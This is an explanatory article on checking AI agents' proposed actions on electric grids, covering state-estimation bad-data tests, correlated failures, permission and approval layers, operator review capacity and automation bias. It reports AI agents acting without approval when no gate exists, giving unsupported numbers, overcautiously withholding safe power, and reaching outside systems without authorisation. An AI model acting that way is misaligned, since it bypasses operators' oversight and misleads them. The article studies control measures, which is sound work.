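In the three-bus example, the check approved an overload because the recorded rating for line 1-3 was wrong. An agent that planned from the same record would also have judged the action safe, and an operator would have seen the agent and the check agree. Their agreement would have been good evidence that neither had made a calculation error, but no evidence that the rating was correct. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calls this a shared-evidence failure, in which an error in a shared measurement or record leads the check to approve an action that breaks a real limit. Such failures could be common, since Rafy's check accepted 30% of unsafe actions when true line ratings were 20% below the recorded ones.

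Control centres already test their measurements for errors. The tests compare meters with one another, so they work only where some meters are redundant.

### How a state estimator finds a faulty meter

A state estimator weights each reading by 1/σ², where σ is the meter's typical error. Suppose two meters measure the same flow. One reads 100 MW with a typical error of 1 MW, and the other reads 104 MW with a typical error of 2 MW. Their weights are 1 and 1/4, so the estimate is (100 + 104/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 100.8 MW, much closer to the more accurate meter's reading. In lecture notes at Purdue University, Kekatos derives this rule by assuming that meter errors follow a Gaussian bell curve and finding the state that makes the readings most likely.

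When the readings depend linearly on the state, the whole fit reduces to one formula. Netto, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids*, write it as:

x̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹ HᵀR⁻¹z

The list z holds the readings, and x̂ is the estimated state. Each row of the matrix H describes how one reading depends on the state, and R is a diagonal matrix of the meters' variances, σ². The residuals, r = z − Hx̂, are the differences between the readings and the fitted values.

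*Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes a widely used pair of tests on these residuals. The chi-square test squares each residual, divides it by the meter's variance and adds up the results. If the total is larger than ordinary meter errors would plausibly produce, at least one reading is probably bad. The largest-normalised-residual test then looks for the faulty meter by dividing each residual by its typical size when all meters work normally:

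rᵢᴺ = |rᵢ| / (σᵢ √Sᵢᵢ)

Sᵢᵢ is a number between 0 and 1, the share of meter i's error that shows up in its own residual. If the largest rᵢᴺ exceeds a threshold, usually 3, the program treats meter i as faulty. It removes the reading and solves again, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) explains. It repeats this until no rᵢᴺ exceeds the threshold. Instead of removing the reading, the program can subtract the estimated error and keep the corrected value.

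### When a wrong reading raises no alarm

Suppose bus 1 in the three-bus grid generates 126 MW and bus 2 generates 24 MW, while customers at bus 3 use all 150 MW. Line 1-2 then carries 34 MW, line 1-3 carries 92 MW and line 2-3 carries 58 MW. Opening line 1-2 would put all 126 MW from bus 1 on line 1-3, which is rated for 120 MW, so the check should reject the switch. But the meter on line 1-3 is faulty and reads 80 MW. The other meters read correctly, and the estimator assumes a typical error of 2 MW for every meter.

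| Meters in use | Largest normalised residual | Predicted flow on line 1-3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1-2 and 1-3 | None, as both residuals are zero | 114 MW | Wrong approval, no alarm |
| Lines 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3 | 3.5 on all three meters | 114 MW | Alarm, but no way to find the faulty meter |
| All three lines and the power station at bus 1 | 4.9 on line 1-3 | 126 MW after removing that reading | Correct refusal |

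Two meters give two readings for two unknown voltage angles, so the fit matches both exactly and leaves no residuals to test. A third meter adds a cross-check, because in this grid the flow on line 1-3 must equal the sum of the other two flows. The readings miss this by 12 MW, and the fit spreads the mismatch evenly, with 4 MW for each meter. The chi-square total is 3 × 4²/2² = 12, well above 6.6, which ordinary errors exceed only 1% of the time. Identifying the faulty meter takes a fourth meter, because the three residuals are the same size.

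Netto and colleagues call a measurement critical if the state cannot be calculated without it, and redundant otherwise. Both meters in the table's first row are critical, so no residual test can detect an error in either. Errors in redundant measurements can also escape detection, although Netto and colleagues say that bad-data analysis can always detect them. For the meter on line 1-3, Sᵢᵢ is zero with two meters, a third with three and two-thirds with four. A meter with Sᵢᵢ of 0.01 counts as redundant, but its error would have to reach about 30 times its typical size before the normalised residual reached 3. In Xia's simulated feeder, the median Sᵢᵢ was 0.01 for solar installations' readings of their own power output. *Cross-Layered Distributed Data-driven Framework For Enhanced Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Security* (2021) makes the same point by splitting a measurement error into detectable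 and undetectable parts. If the detectable part is small, even a gross error leaves a very small residual.

Other fitting methods still need spare meters, because with only one reading for each unknown, any method can fit a false reading perfectly. *JuliaGrid* (2025) presents open-source software with an estimator that minimises the absolute values of the residuals instead of their squares, and describes separate bad-data analysis as unnecessary with this estimator. But Netto and colleagues note that its performance also depends on redundancy.

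Spare meters cost money. Phasor measurement units, which record voltages and currents with satellite timing, cost between $40,000 and $180,000 each, according to a US government figure that Netto and colleagues cite. A 900-bus transmission grid would need at least 300 of them, costing $12 million to $54 million, just to let operators calculate the grid's state from these devices alone. Local distribution networks usually have far fewer meters for their size, and operators fill the gaps with forecasts of customers' demand. The forecasts in Xia's study had a typical error of 30%.

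Errors in records are harder still to find. They change the matrix H, but the estimator's adjustments to the uncertain demand forecasts can often mask the resulting mismatch. In Xia's simulation, bad-data tests caught gross errors, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position, but missed many smaller ones, such as a wrong impedance for one line. These tests cannot detect a wrong line rating, because ratings do not appear in the estimation equations. The program uses ratings only later, to compare a predicted flow with a limit.

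### The arithmetic of common causes

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and warn that these can defeat redundancy. Suppose two checks each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together once in 10,000 demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Engineers call this share β, and the chance of a joint failure becomes:

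P = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

Here p is the chance that one check fails. The two checks now fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and 10 of those failures come from the shared cause. Adding a third check exposed to the same cause would lower the total only from about 11 to 10, while halving β would lower it to about 6. An operator would therefore gain more from removing shared causes than from adding more checks of the same kind.

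To find shared causes, nuclear engineers look for similarities between components. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that have a high potential to fail together, usually because they have the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For an AI agent and its check, the equivalents would be a shared data feed, network model, software supplier or language model. The value of β also depends on the fault. Separately written programs might seldom share a coding error, but a wrong rating in a shared database affects every check that uses it.

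### Separately written programs that fail together

Having different people write the agent's software and the check's removes some shared causes of error, but different people also make the same mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

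The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute revealed ambiguities. One of their hypotheses is that some parts of a problem are harder than others,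 so different people make mistakes in the same places.

AI coding agents have a similar weakness. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents based on 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs written by different agents in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

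Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. A vote can correct a mistake that one program makes alone, but two programs with the same mistake outvote the third. Both experiments used one small programming problem, so their ratios would not apply directly to grid software.

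Using a second language model as the reviewer does not ensure independence either. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), a study of communication networks, two verifier agents based on different language models missed defects that the researchers had inserted, while a set of explicit rules found them.

In these programming experiments, every program received correct input. But if two grid checks read the same wrong record, they would give the same wrong answer even if their code were completely different.

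### Checking the voltage with separate meters

Xia's study tests a check that collects some of its own evidence. The study simulates a feeder (a local distribution network supplied from one substation) with 123 buses and 26 solar installations, whose output the operator caps to keep voltages down. It uses 1,654 requests, each to raise the caps for a group of two to five installations. A request is unsafe if any voltage would end up outside 0.95 to 1.05 times its nominal value. The requests could have come from any kind of proposer, so the comparison of checks does not depend on a particular AI system.

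One model of the feeder stands in for the real grid and determines what each action does. The checks use only a second model, which Xia built from the operator's records and could add errors to. Rafy's main trial used a single model for both purposes.

The basic check combines an AC power-flow calculation with the chi-square and largest-normalised-residual tests. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia's improved check approves a request only if it passes the basic check and then further tests, which follow three rules.

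The first rule is to recheck the safety claim itself with independent meters. Smart meters at customers' premises measure voltage and report it through a different channel from the one that carries the solar installations' data. The check takes a meter's reading, adds the rise that the model predicts at that point, and compares the sum with the limit:

yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ vₘₐₓ + τ

Here yⱼ is the reading at point j, Δv̂ⱼ is the predicted rise, vₘₐₓ is 1.05, and τ is a tolerance, which was zero in the main tests. Suppose the state estimate puts a voltage at 1.034 and the model predicts a rise of 0.013. The basic check calculates 1.047 and approves. If a smart meter at that point reads 1.039, the improved check calculates 1.052 and refuses. A test that only compared the meter with the estimate could easily treat the difference of 0.005 as meter error.

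The second rule is to choose the meters without relying on the suspect estimate. The check reads four meters, at the points where the model predicts the action will raise the voltage most. If it chose the points with the highest estimated voltages, an estimate that was too low in one place could keep the check from reading the meter there. For the same reason, it calculates the rise from the caps the operator has set, not from the output the installations report.

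The third rule is to try part of the action first. The check applies half of the request if voltages would stay within limits even with a response 1.5 times as strong as predicted, and a quarter otherwise. It then compares the change at the meters with the predicted change. A meter that always reads slightly high doesn't affect this comparison, because its error cancels when the check subtracts one reading from the other. If the voltage rises by much more than the model predicted, the model is wrong, even if every voltage is still within limits.

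The table gives the share of unsafe requests that each of four versions of the check approved when a record or setting was wrong. The last row gives the share of safe requests that each version rejected when all records and settings were correct.

| Error in the operator's information | Basic check | Smart meters added | Trial step added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar installation recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 28% | 21% | 12% |
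| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 12% | 23% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator reported one step too low | 14% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| Safe requests rejected, no errors | 3% | 21% | 3% | 22% |

Wrong phase labels were the most dangerous errors. A feeder carries power on three sets of wires, called phases, and a small solar installation connects to only one of them. If the record lists the wrong phase, the model predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place. The smart meters only partly correct this, because the operator uses the same records to work out which phase each meter is on, so one wrong label can undermine both the model's prediction and the supposedly independent reading. The trial step helps because it tests how the feeder responds, but a quarter-sized step often changed the voltage too little to stand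 out from meter noise.

The separate channel added little protection against wrong records. When Xia's check used fresh readings from the solar installations instead of the smart meters, unsafe approvals with wrong phase labels were 29%, compared with 28% with the meters. Most of the improvement from the meters therefore came from comparing a measured voltage with the limit. The separate channel matters when the installations' own data is false. In Xia's tests of deliberate tampering, independent evidence greatly reduced unsafe approvals but did not eliminate them.

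Comparing the smart-meter readings directly lets one reading block the action. Feeding them into the state estimator instead would average them with all its other data, including any that was wrong. Neither approach was always better. When automatic voltage control was off but recorded as on, the estimator with the extra readings approved about six percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct comparison, at similar rates of false rejection.

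The improved check rejected 22% of safe requests, but Xia deliberately made the requests difficult. Every safe one would have brought the highest voltage to within 1% of the limit. With smart meters alone, the check rejected 56% of the safe requests that came within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Giving the basic check a stricter limit would have been much cruder. With a 0.5% margin, it approved 13% of unsafe requests when the table's phase labels were wrong and none with the table's other three errors, but it rejected 51% of safe requests. With a 1% margin, it rejected every safe request.

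Extra meters also increase false rejections, since each one adds a reading that meter error could push past the limit. The improved check rejected 11% of safe requests with one meter and 37% with sixteen. Fetching the readings takes minutes, which could be acceptable for raising a solar cap but would use up most or all of a five-minute dispatch cycle.

To save time, Xia suggests running the extra tests only on requests that the model predicts will come close to the limit. But the prediction comes from the same estimate and records that the extra tests are meant to verify, so a wrong phase label could make a dangerous request appear well within the limit. An operator who used this shortcut would also need to run the full check on a random sample of the other requests.

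Xia is the study's only author, and all the results come from simulated snapshots of one feeder. The simulated meters had random errors but no delays. The checks also did somewhat worse on new cases than on the ones used to tune them. Settings meant to reject 10% of safe requests rejected 15% to 18% of the safe requests in new cases.

### Language models with access to the meters

Xia also used three of Anthropic's Claude language models as proposers. In November 2026, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each handled simulated requests, using tools to run the state estimator, predict an action's effect, read smart meters and try a small step. They could approve a request in full or in part, reject it, or pass it to a person.

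The agents often checked the estimate without being told to. Haiku read smart meters in 89% of these runs, Opus in 97% and Sonnet in all of them. On 23 unsafe requests with wrong phase labels, a simple program that trusted the estimate exceeded the voltage limit 13 times. Haiku exceeded it four times, Sonnet once and Opus never. When Xia applied the external check to the same 69 decisions, one violation remained.

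Written instructions did not clearly improve on the models' own judgement. With the checking procedure in their prompts, Haiku exceeded the limit once, Sonnet four times and Opus twice, differences small enough to be chance. A program that exactly followed the written procedure exceeded the limit six times, because rules simple enough for a prompt are coarser than the external check's statistical tests. The agents were also cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the solar power requested on safe requests with correct data and no instructions. The trusting program combined with the external check released 96%.

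In another trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the improved check as a tool. When using it was optional, Haiku called it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Xia then made the check mandatory, so the simulated grid accepted only actions the check had approved. Haiku exceeded the limit in 10 of 164 unsafe requests when the check was optional and in 12 when it was mandatory. For Sonnet, the counts were 11 and 14. Neither difference was statistically significant.

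Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations because the check had approved every action that still caused one, except in one case where the trial step itself slightly exceeded the limit. Almost all these misses involved wrong phase labels, and most followed the smaller trial step. The check approved 135 actions after a quarter-sized step, of which 44 were unsafe, compared with 1 out of 119 after a half-sized step. Part of this gap probably arises because the check uses the smaller step when there is less room below the limit. A larger step would reveal more errors in the model but would be more likely to push the voltage too high.

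A compulsory check matters more for a proposer that does not look for independent evidence. Xia's trials included a program that never called the check. With wrong phase labels, the program exceeded the limit in 18 of 50 unsafe requests when the check was voluntary. When the check was compulsory, the program caused no violations, but it also released no solar power because it never obtained an approval. The trials covered one family of models, with tools that Xia designed, so they do not show how often other agents would check for themselves.

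## Permission and human approval

Even a compulsory consequence check with its own evidence, like the one in Xia's last trials, tests only whether an action is safe, not whether the system proposing it has permission to take it. Suppose a utility's demand-forecasting program sends a power station a command to raise its output by 5 MW. The grid could easily absorb the change, but the program has no authority over generators. Conversely, a shift engineer who has that authority might order a change that overloads a line. A validation layer therefore has to test safety and permission separately, and an action has to pass both tests at the moment it takes effect.

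### Limits the model cannot change

*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) states that engineers must define an agent's permissions before applying a general AI system to power systems, and that agents should not set safety boundaries or make operating decisions by themselves. It adds that the system's design must enforce these limits. A prompt instruction such as "never open a line without approval" does not enforce them, because a language model can misinterpret it or fail to follow it.

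The most basic way to limit an agent is to restrict its credentials, the passwords or keys that equipment requires before it accepts a command. An agent whose credentials only let it read measurements cannot operate a switch, whatever it decides to do. If the agent needs to act, the validation layer can hold the equipment credentials and send commands on the agent's behalf.

A list of allowed commands narrows this further. It might let the agent change the output of four named generators by up to 50 MW each time, and the layer would reject everything else, including harmless commands that nobody thought to list. A step budget caps the number of actions an agent can attempt for one request, which stops it from repeating a failed action indefinitely. But an agent with a budget of five steps could still change output by 250 MW without human approval, so an operator would also need to cap the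 total change.

Any action beyond these limits needs a person's approval first, and each approval must cover one exact action. If an operator approved "moving generation from west to east", the agent could use that approval to move 60 MW and then 600 MW.

### A permission layer in a simulated control room

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, published in September 2026, built limits of this kind into an assistant for transmission operators. It works on a computer model of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 46 lines, which uses historical measurements. An operator types a request, and a language model chooses among nine tools, which can retrieve data or run a power-flow calculation, for example. Software between the language model and the tools enforces four rules:

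1. Only tools on an approved list can run.
2. No request can use more than a set number of steps, normally five.
3. No action with side effects can run until the operator approves it.
4. Every number in the results comes directly from a tool's output or the request's validated settings, and the software inserts it with its unit and time.

When the language model proposes an action with side effects, the software issues an approval token. The token works once, for one user, session, tool and set of arguments, and by default it expires after 300 seconds.

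Mylonas and colleagues ran 118 tasks three times on each of four language models, 1,416 runs in total. The models completed 90% to 94% of the tasks, and no run broke any of the four rules, even in tests of deliberate tampering. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with almost two seconds for the language model.

If a rule holds in all n runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 1,416 runs, the bound is about 0.2%. But only 180 of those runs involved a task that required approval, so the bound for the approval rule is about 1.7%. Both bounds are based on a fixed set of test tasks, and the failure rate in a real control room could be higher.

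The researchers then removed the layer and ran one of the models on the same tasks.

| Result | With the layer | Without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that needed approval but went ahead without it | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Runs that exceeded the step budget | 0 of 354 | 8 of 354 |
| Answers in which the data supported every number | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 |
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 |

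In 36 of the 45 runs with an unapproved action, the operator had asked for the action in an ordinary request, and the tool ran because there was no gate. The result shows that the approval step came entirely from the layer. The model also completed fewer tasks, mostly because its answers contained numbers that the data did not support. This happened in 94 of its 98 failures, although it chose the right tool almost as often as before.

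None of the tools could affect the grid. The actions that needed approval were a simulation of line outages and two forecasting runs, and a test script acted as the operator. In three runs of a separate, larger trial with the same model, the request named two lines, but the model asked for approval to simulate the loss of only one. The gate compares the action with the approval, not with the operator's original request, so it worked as designed. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs in that trial, the model chose the wrong data or settings, such as the solar forecast instead of the wind forecast. The numbers were genuine and correctly labelled, so someone had to read the label to notice the mistake. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study whether operators notice such mistakes.

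### Approvals that go out of date

In this design, the action runs as soon as the operator approves it, so the grid has time to change only between the proposal and the approval. The 300-second limit keeps that gap short, but the token is not tied to the state of the grid and stays valid even if a line trips in the meantime. Other approvals have to last much longer. For example, an engineer might approve a switching operation in the evening for the following morning.

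*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to detect approvals that have gone stale. Its examples come from insurance and similar business processes. In one, an AI agent that may settle claims below $5,000 approves a payment of $4,800. Before the money is sent, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires a senior person's approval. The original approval was valid when it was given, but using it now would break the rule.

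Their controller records every fact, rule and grant of authority that an approval depended on. If any of these changes, the approval lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the old value returns. Immediately before an action takes effect, the software that sends it checks with the controller that the approval still stands. No new information can enter the controller's log between this check and the moment the action is sent.

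Bhadane and colleagues tested the controller on 42 scripted cases without a live AI agent. Fifteen approvals became invalid, and the controller identified all of them. It stopped 14 of the approved actions. The other had already been sent while its approval was valid, so the system had to compensate for its effect. A comparison system identified none of the invalid approvals, because the researchers had designed it not to recheck approvals.

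This is a weak comparison, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. A system that rechecked the current rules before each action could have caught many of the same cases. The researchers also wrote the cases, and two of the four have email addresses at RunCtrl, a vendor. The replay shows that the controller's logic works as specified, but not that a utility would need it instead of a simpler recheck. The controller also sent more decisions to people, 14 of 43 proposed actions compared with 5.

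A grid operator would have to decide which changes should trigger a new decision. Bhadane and colleagues also tried a version in which any change to a case did so. In five cases with many irrelevant events, that version made 74 unnecessary re-decisions, while the selective version made none. Grid measurements change every few seconds, so responding to every change would cancel every approval almost immediately.

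A tolerance would work better. In the two-line example, after the 60 MW move, the northern line would carry N + 0.4S − 30 MW if the southern line failed, where N and S are the present flows on the northern and southern lines. The limit is 435 MW, so the approval could remain valid as long as N + 0.4S is at most 465 MW. With N at 380 MW, it would remain valid if S rose from 200 to 210 MW, but not if S rose to 220 MW.

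Repeating the whole consequence check just before release would also cover all the other lines, but it would miss anything the network model doesn't contain. For example, an engineer might have approved the switching because a repair crew was due to leave the site by nine. If the crew is still there, the power-flow calculation will pass, and only a recorded condition or a phone call will stop the command.

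### How many proposals one operator can examine

Every decision has a latest useful moment. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call it the Last Time To Decide:

Last Time To Decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose the protection system will disconnect an overloaded line at 10:20, and the power stations need 12 minutes to move 60 MW. Somebody has to decide by 10:08. If the alarm sounds at 10:00 and the AI system and the automatic checks take two minutes, the operator has six minutes left. Mussi and colleagues call it an open question how far human oversight is feasible in such settings.

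How much time an operator has depends on the type of decision. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on observations of operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of the German one. A day ahead, operators have time to compare several weather scenarios, but the forecasts are uncertain. On the day itself, they can prepare a set of plans and adjust them as the forecasts improve. After an unexpected outage, they know what is wrong but have to act quickly. In the paper's design for this situation, the operator gives the AI system less than five minutes to search for plans and then chooses one.

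TenneT already uses GridOptions, an AI tool that recommends ways to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions offers only a mode in which people keep full control. Al-Refai and colleagues report that GAIA, a language model for power dispatch, also leaves final decisions to human dispatchers.

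The people who approve AI decisions have other work. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, wrote that operators had to deal with more information, uncertainty and software than before, and that existing supervision tools could not keep up. Through interviews and questionnaires, Svensson found that a more volatile grid had shifted control-room operators' tasks from monitoring to action. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, added that experienced operators have little time to mentor newcomers.

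A rough calculation shows what this means for approvals. Suppose a proper examination takes four minutes: one to compare the proposal with current measurements, two to study the predicted effect of outages, and one to call a substation or look for an alternative. Suppose also that each alarm takes one minute and that phone calls, switching and record-keeping take 16 minutes of every hour. The number of proposals an operator can examine in an hour is then:

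(60 − 16 − number of alarms) / 4

| Type of hour | Alarms | Minutes left for approvals | Proposals properly examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 8 | 36 | 9 |
| Normal | 20 | 24 | 6 |
| Disturbance | 40 | 4 | 1 |

An agent that makes one proposal every five-minute dispatch cycle produces 12 an hour. In a normal hour, the operator could spend two minutes on each, half the time needed to review it. During a disturbance, when a bad decision would do the most harm, the operator could spend 20 seconds on each.

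Even six an hour is optimistic, because proposals do not arrive at regular intervals. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and examination times vary at random, the average time from request to decision is one hour divided by the difference between hourly capacity and hourly demand. With a capacity of six an hour, the average is 20 minutes if three proposals arrive an hour and one hour if five do. A five-minute token would usually expire before the operator reached a decision.

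The inputs are assumptions, and a utility would need to measure its own. But unless each review takes much less than four minutes, one person cannot approve everything a busy agent proposes. The operator can reserve human approval for a few large or unusual actions, as with the 50 MW threshold, and rely on automatic checks for the rest.

### Whether people notice wrong advice

An operator with enough time may still approve a bad proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion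 was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Operators would probably soon stop trusting an AI tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. Rarer errors might be harder to notice, since operators would have less reason to look for them. In simulations of process control, wrong advice from a previously reliable aid reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. This is a reason for a validation layer to withhold a doubtful recommendation instead of showing it with a warning.

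Other evidence suggests that people can trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment with cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public, who did an identification task in which they answered, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. In a control room, this behavior would cause delays and lead operators to reject correct advice. The experiment did not test whether people miss a problem because the AI system fails to report it.

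*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks. Grid operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so radiologists are a better comparison than online workers, but the radiologists' results show that experts can still be prone to automation bias.

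There is very little direct evidence from grids. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of an AI tool that recommends how to prepare for outages. The test measures completion time, trust and workload, but the published trial had only one pilot participant. Studies of other control rooms are larger. For *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people worked in a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23, one of which had AI support. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, so their responses may differ from those of experienced operators.

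The design of the approval screen can also affect how often operators correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A screen that lets operators approve with one click but requires a written reason for a refusal would therefore encourage approval. Adding a second approver may not help much. According to *Check the box!*, two-person crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Explaining the bias to participants and encouraging them to verify the system's output improved their performance.

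An approver in a validation layer is also at a disadvantage because the consequence check has already removed the proposals that look unsafe in the network model. Any harmful proposals that remain look safe, like the one with the wrong line rating in the three-bus example. The approver adds protection only by using evidence that the check lacks, such as information from a call to the substation or knowledge of recent repairs.

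### Whether AI agents should control the bulk grid

In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, who blogs about grid security rules, argues that an AI agent should never control or monitor the bulk grid, the network of large power stations and transmission lines. He says people accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk before using it and trust the supplier to fix serious faults. He thinks large language models meet neither condition, because their internal structure is too complex for anyone to audit definitively and a fix may stop one fault without preventing a slightly different version. Alrich writes that "the grid needs 100% certainty", whereas an agent that can disconnect a line in an emergency might make up the emergency.

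No part of a grid offers that certainty. Relays misoperate and engineers make mistakes, which is one reason for the N-1 rule. Nobody can audit an operator's brain either, so utilities rely on background checks, training and limited authority. Alrich's point about fixes is stronger. Unlike one tired engineer's mistake, a fault in a language model exists in every copy, and several control centres could encounter it on the same day.

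Alrich accepts a language model that advises an authorised person, because the person makes the decision. He says that if anyone would follow such advice blindly, the industry has a much bigger problem. The radiology results suggest that even competent people can follow wrong advice. An operator with 20 seconds per proposal is close to letting the model decide. If the operator's own commands bypass the validation layer, the model's advice reaches the equipment with less checking than a command from the agent would.

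Mylonas and colleagues take the opposing view, that nobody needs to audit a model whose commands must pass an enforced outer check. They call the language model an "untrusted but useful component". Their four rules held for every model they tried, although the models differed in ability, but the rules govern permission and the origin of numbers, not physical safety. For safety, their argument depends on the consequence check being accurate and the agent having no other route to the equipment. Rafy's and Xia's checks both approved harmful actions when their records were wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had reached outside systems without authorisation, so a utility could not assume that its agent was isolated.

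The outer check is most convincing when engineers can calculate the worst that the permitted commands could do. In the two-line example, an agent that can move generation by at most 50 MW in total from the operator's schedule can raise the northern line's flow after an outage by at most half that amount, 25 MW. If the operator keeps 25 MW of spare capacity on that line, and enough on every other line the move affects, the agent cannot cause an overload through these commands. The spare capacity costs money, and the calculation still needs an accurate network model, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the language model.

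Alrich's example of a false emergency is harder. If the agent can disconnect only one line and the grid meets the N-1 rule, a false alarm should not overload anything else. In a real disturbance, however, the grid may already have lost a line and be unable to withstand losing another. The layer would then need its own evidence that the emergency is real, within the seconds or minutes available. If an agent can operate many switches, engineers would have to examine a vast number of combinations to find the worst case. Alrich's argument for exclusion is therefore much stronger for such an agent than for one that can adjust a few generators within a fixed range.

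## Protection devices and fallback control

If a harmful command gets past every check on data, consequences and permission, devices at the equipment are the last protection against damage. Most of these are much older than AI. Fallback control instead keeps the equipment running after a check rejects a command or the AI system fails.

### Devices that act without the control centre

Some of these devices act on a command as it arrives. An interlock blocks a command that would be dangerous given the equipment's current position. For example, it can keep an earthing switch, which connects a line to the ground for maintenance, from closing while the line is live. A hard limit keeps a setpoint, or target value, within a fixed range, such as no higher than the eastern generator's 300 MW maximum in the 60 MW example.

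Relays respond to the condition of the grid instead of to commands. Besides detecting short circuits, they carry out automatic load shedding, disconnecting blocks of customers when the frequency falls below a preset level. After a power station fails, the frequency of the remaining grid initially falls at a rate of:

ΔP × f₀ / (2 × H × S)

ΔP is the lost generation, f₀ is the normal frequency and S is the combined rating of the remaining generators. H is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply their full rated output. If a 60-hertz grid loses 1,000 MW, S is 10,000 megavolt-amperes and H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz per second. At that rate, it would reach 59.3 hertz, a plausible level for the first block of load shedding, in slightly under a second. Control centres receive new readings only every few seconds, so the relays would probably have acted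 before a central validation layer received any data showing the failure.

Remedial action schemes are emergency responses that engineers program in advance. If two particular lines trip, a scheme might immediately disconnect a certain generator so that the remaining lines do not overload. According to *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by PSRC, the protection committee of the engineering society IEEE, such schemes can be unreliable when the grid's layout keeps changing. An AI agent that often switches lines in and out would worsen this problem. Engineers would have to check which schemes each permitted switching action affects.

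Load shedding and most remedial action schemes, like line protection, act too fast for a central validation layer to approve each operation. None of these protections should depend on the AI system or its data. If a relay and the AI system shared a data feed, a frozen feed could mislead the AI system and disable the relay at the same time, which is a common-cause failure. A relay needs its own measurements and power supply, and settings that the AI system's credentials cannot change. The AI system could still suggest new settings for engineers to test.

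Independent protection can also be wrong. Engineers call a relay dependable if it operates whenever there is a fault, and secure if it operates only when there is one. PSRC notes that a more secure relay tends to be slower or less sensitive, while a faster one tends to trip falsely more often. In February 2025, protection on a transmission line in Chile operated falsely and started a national blackout.

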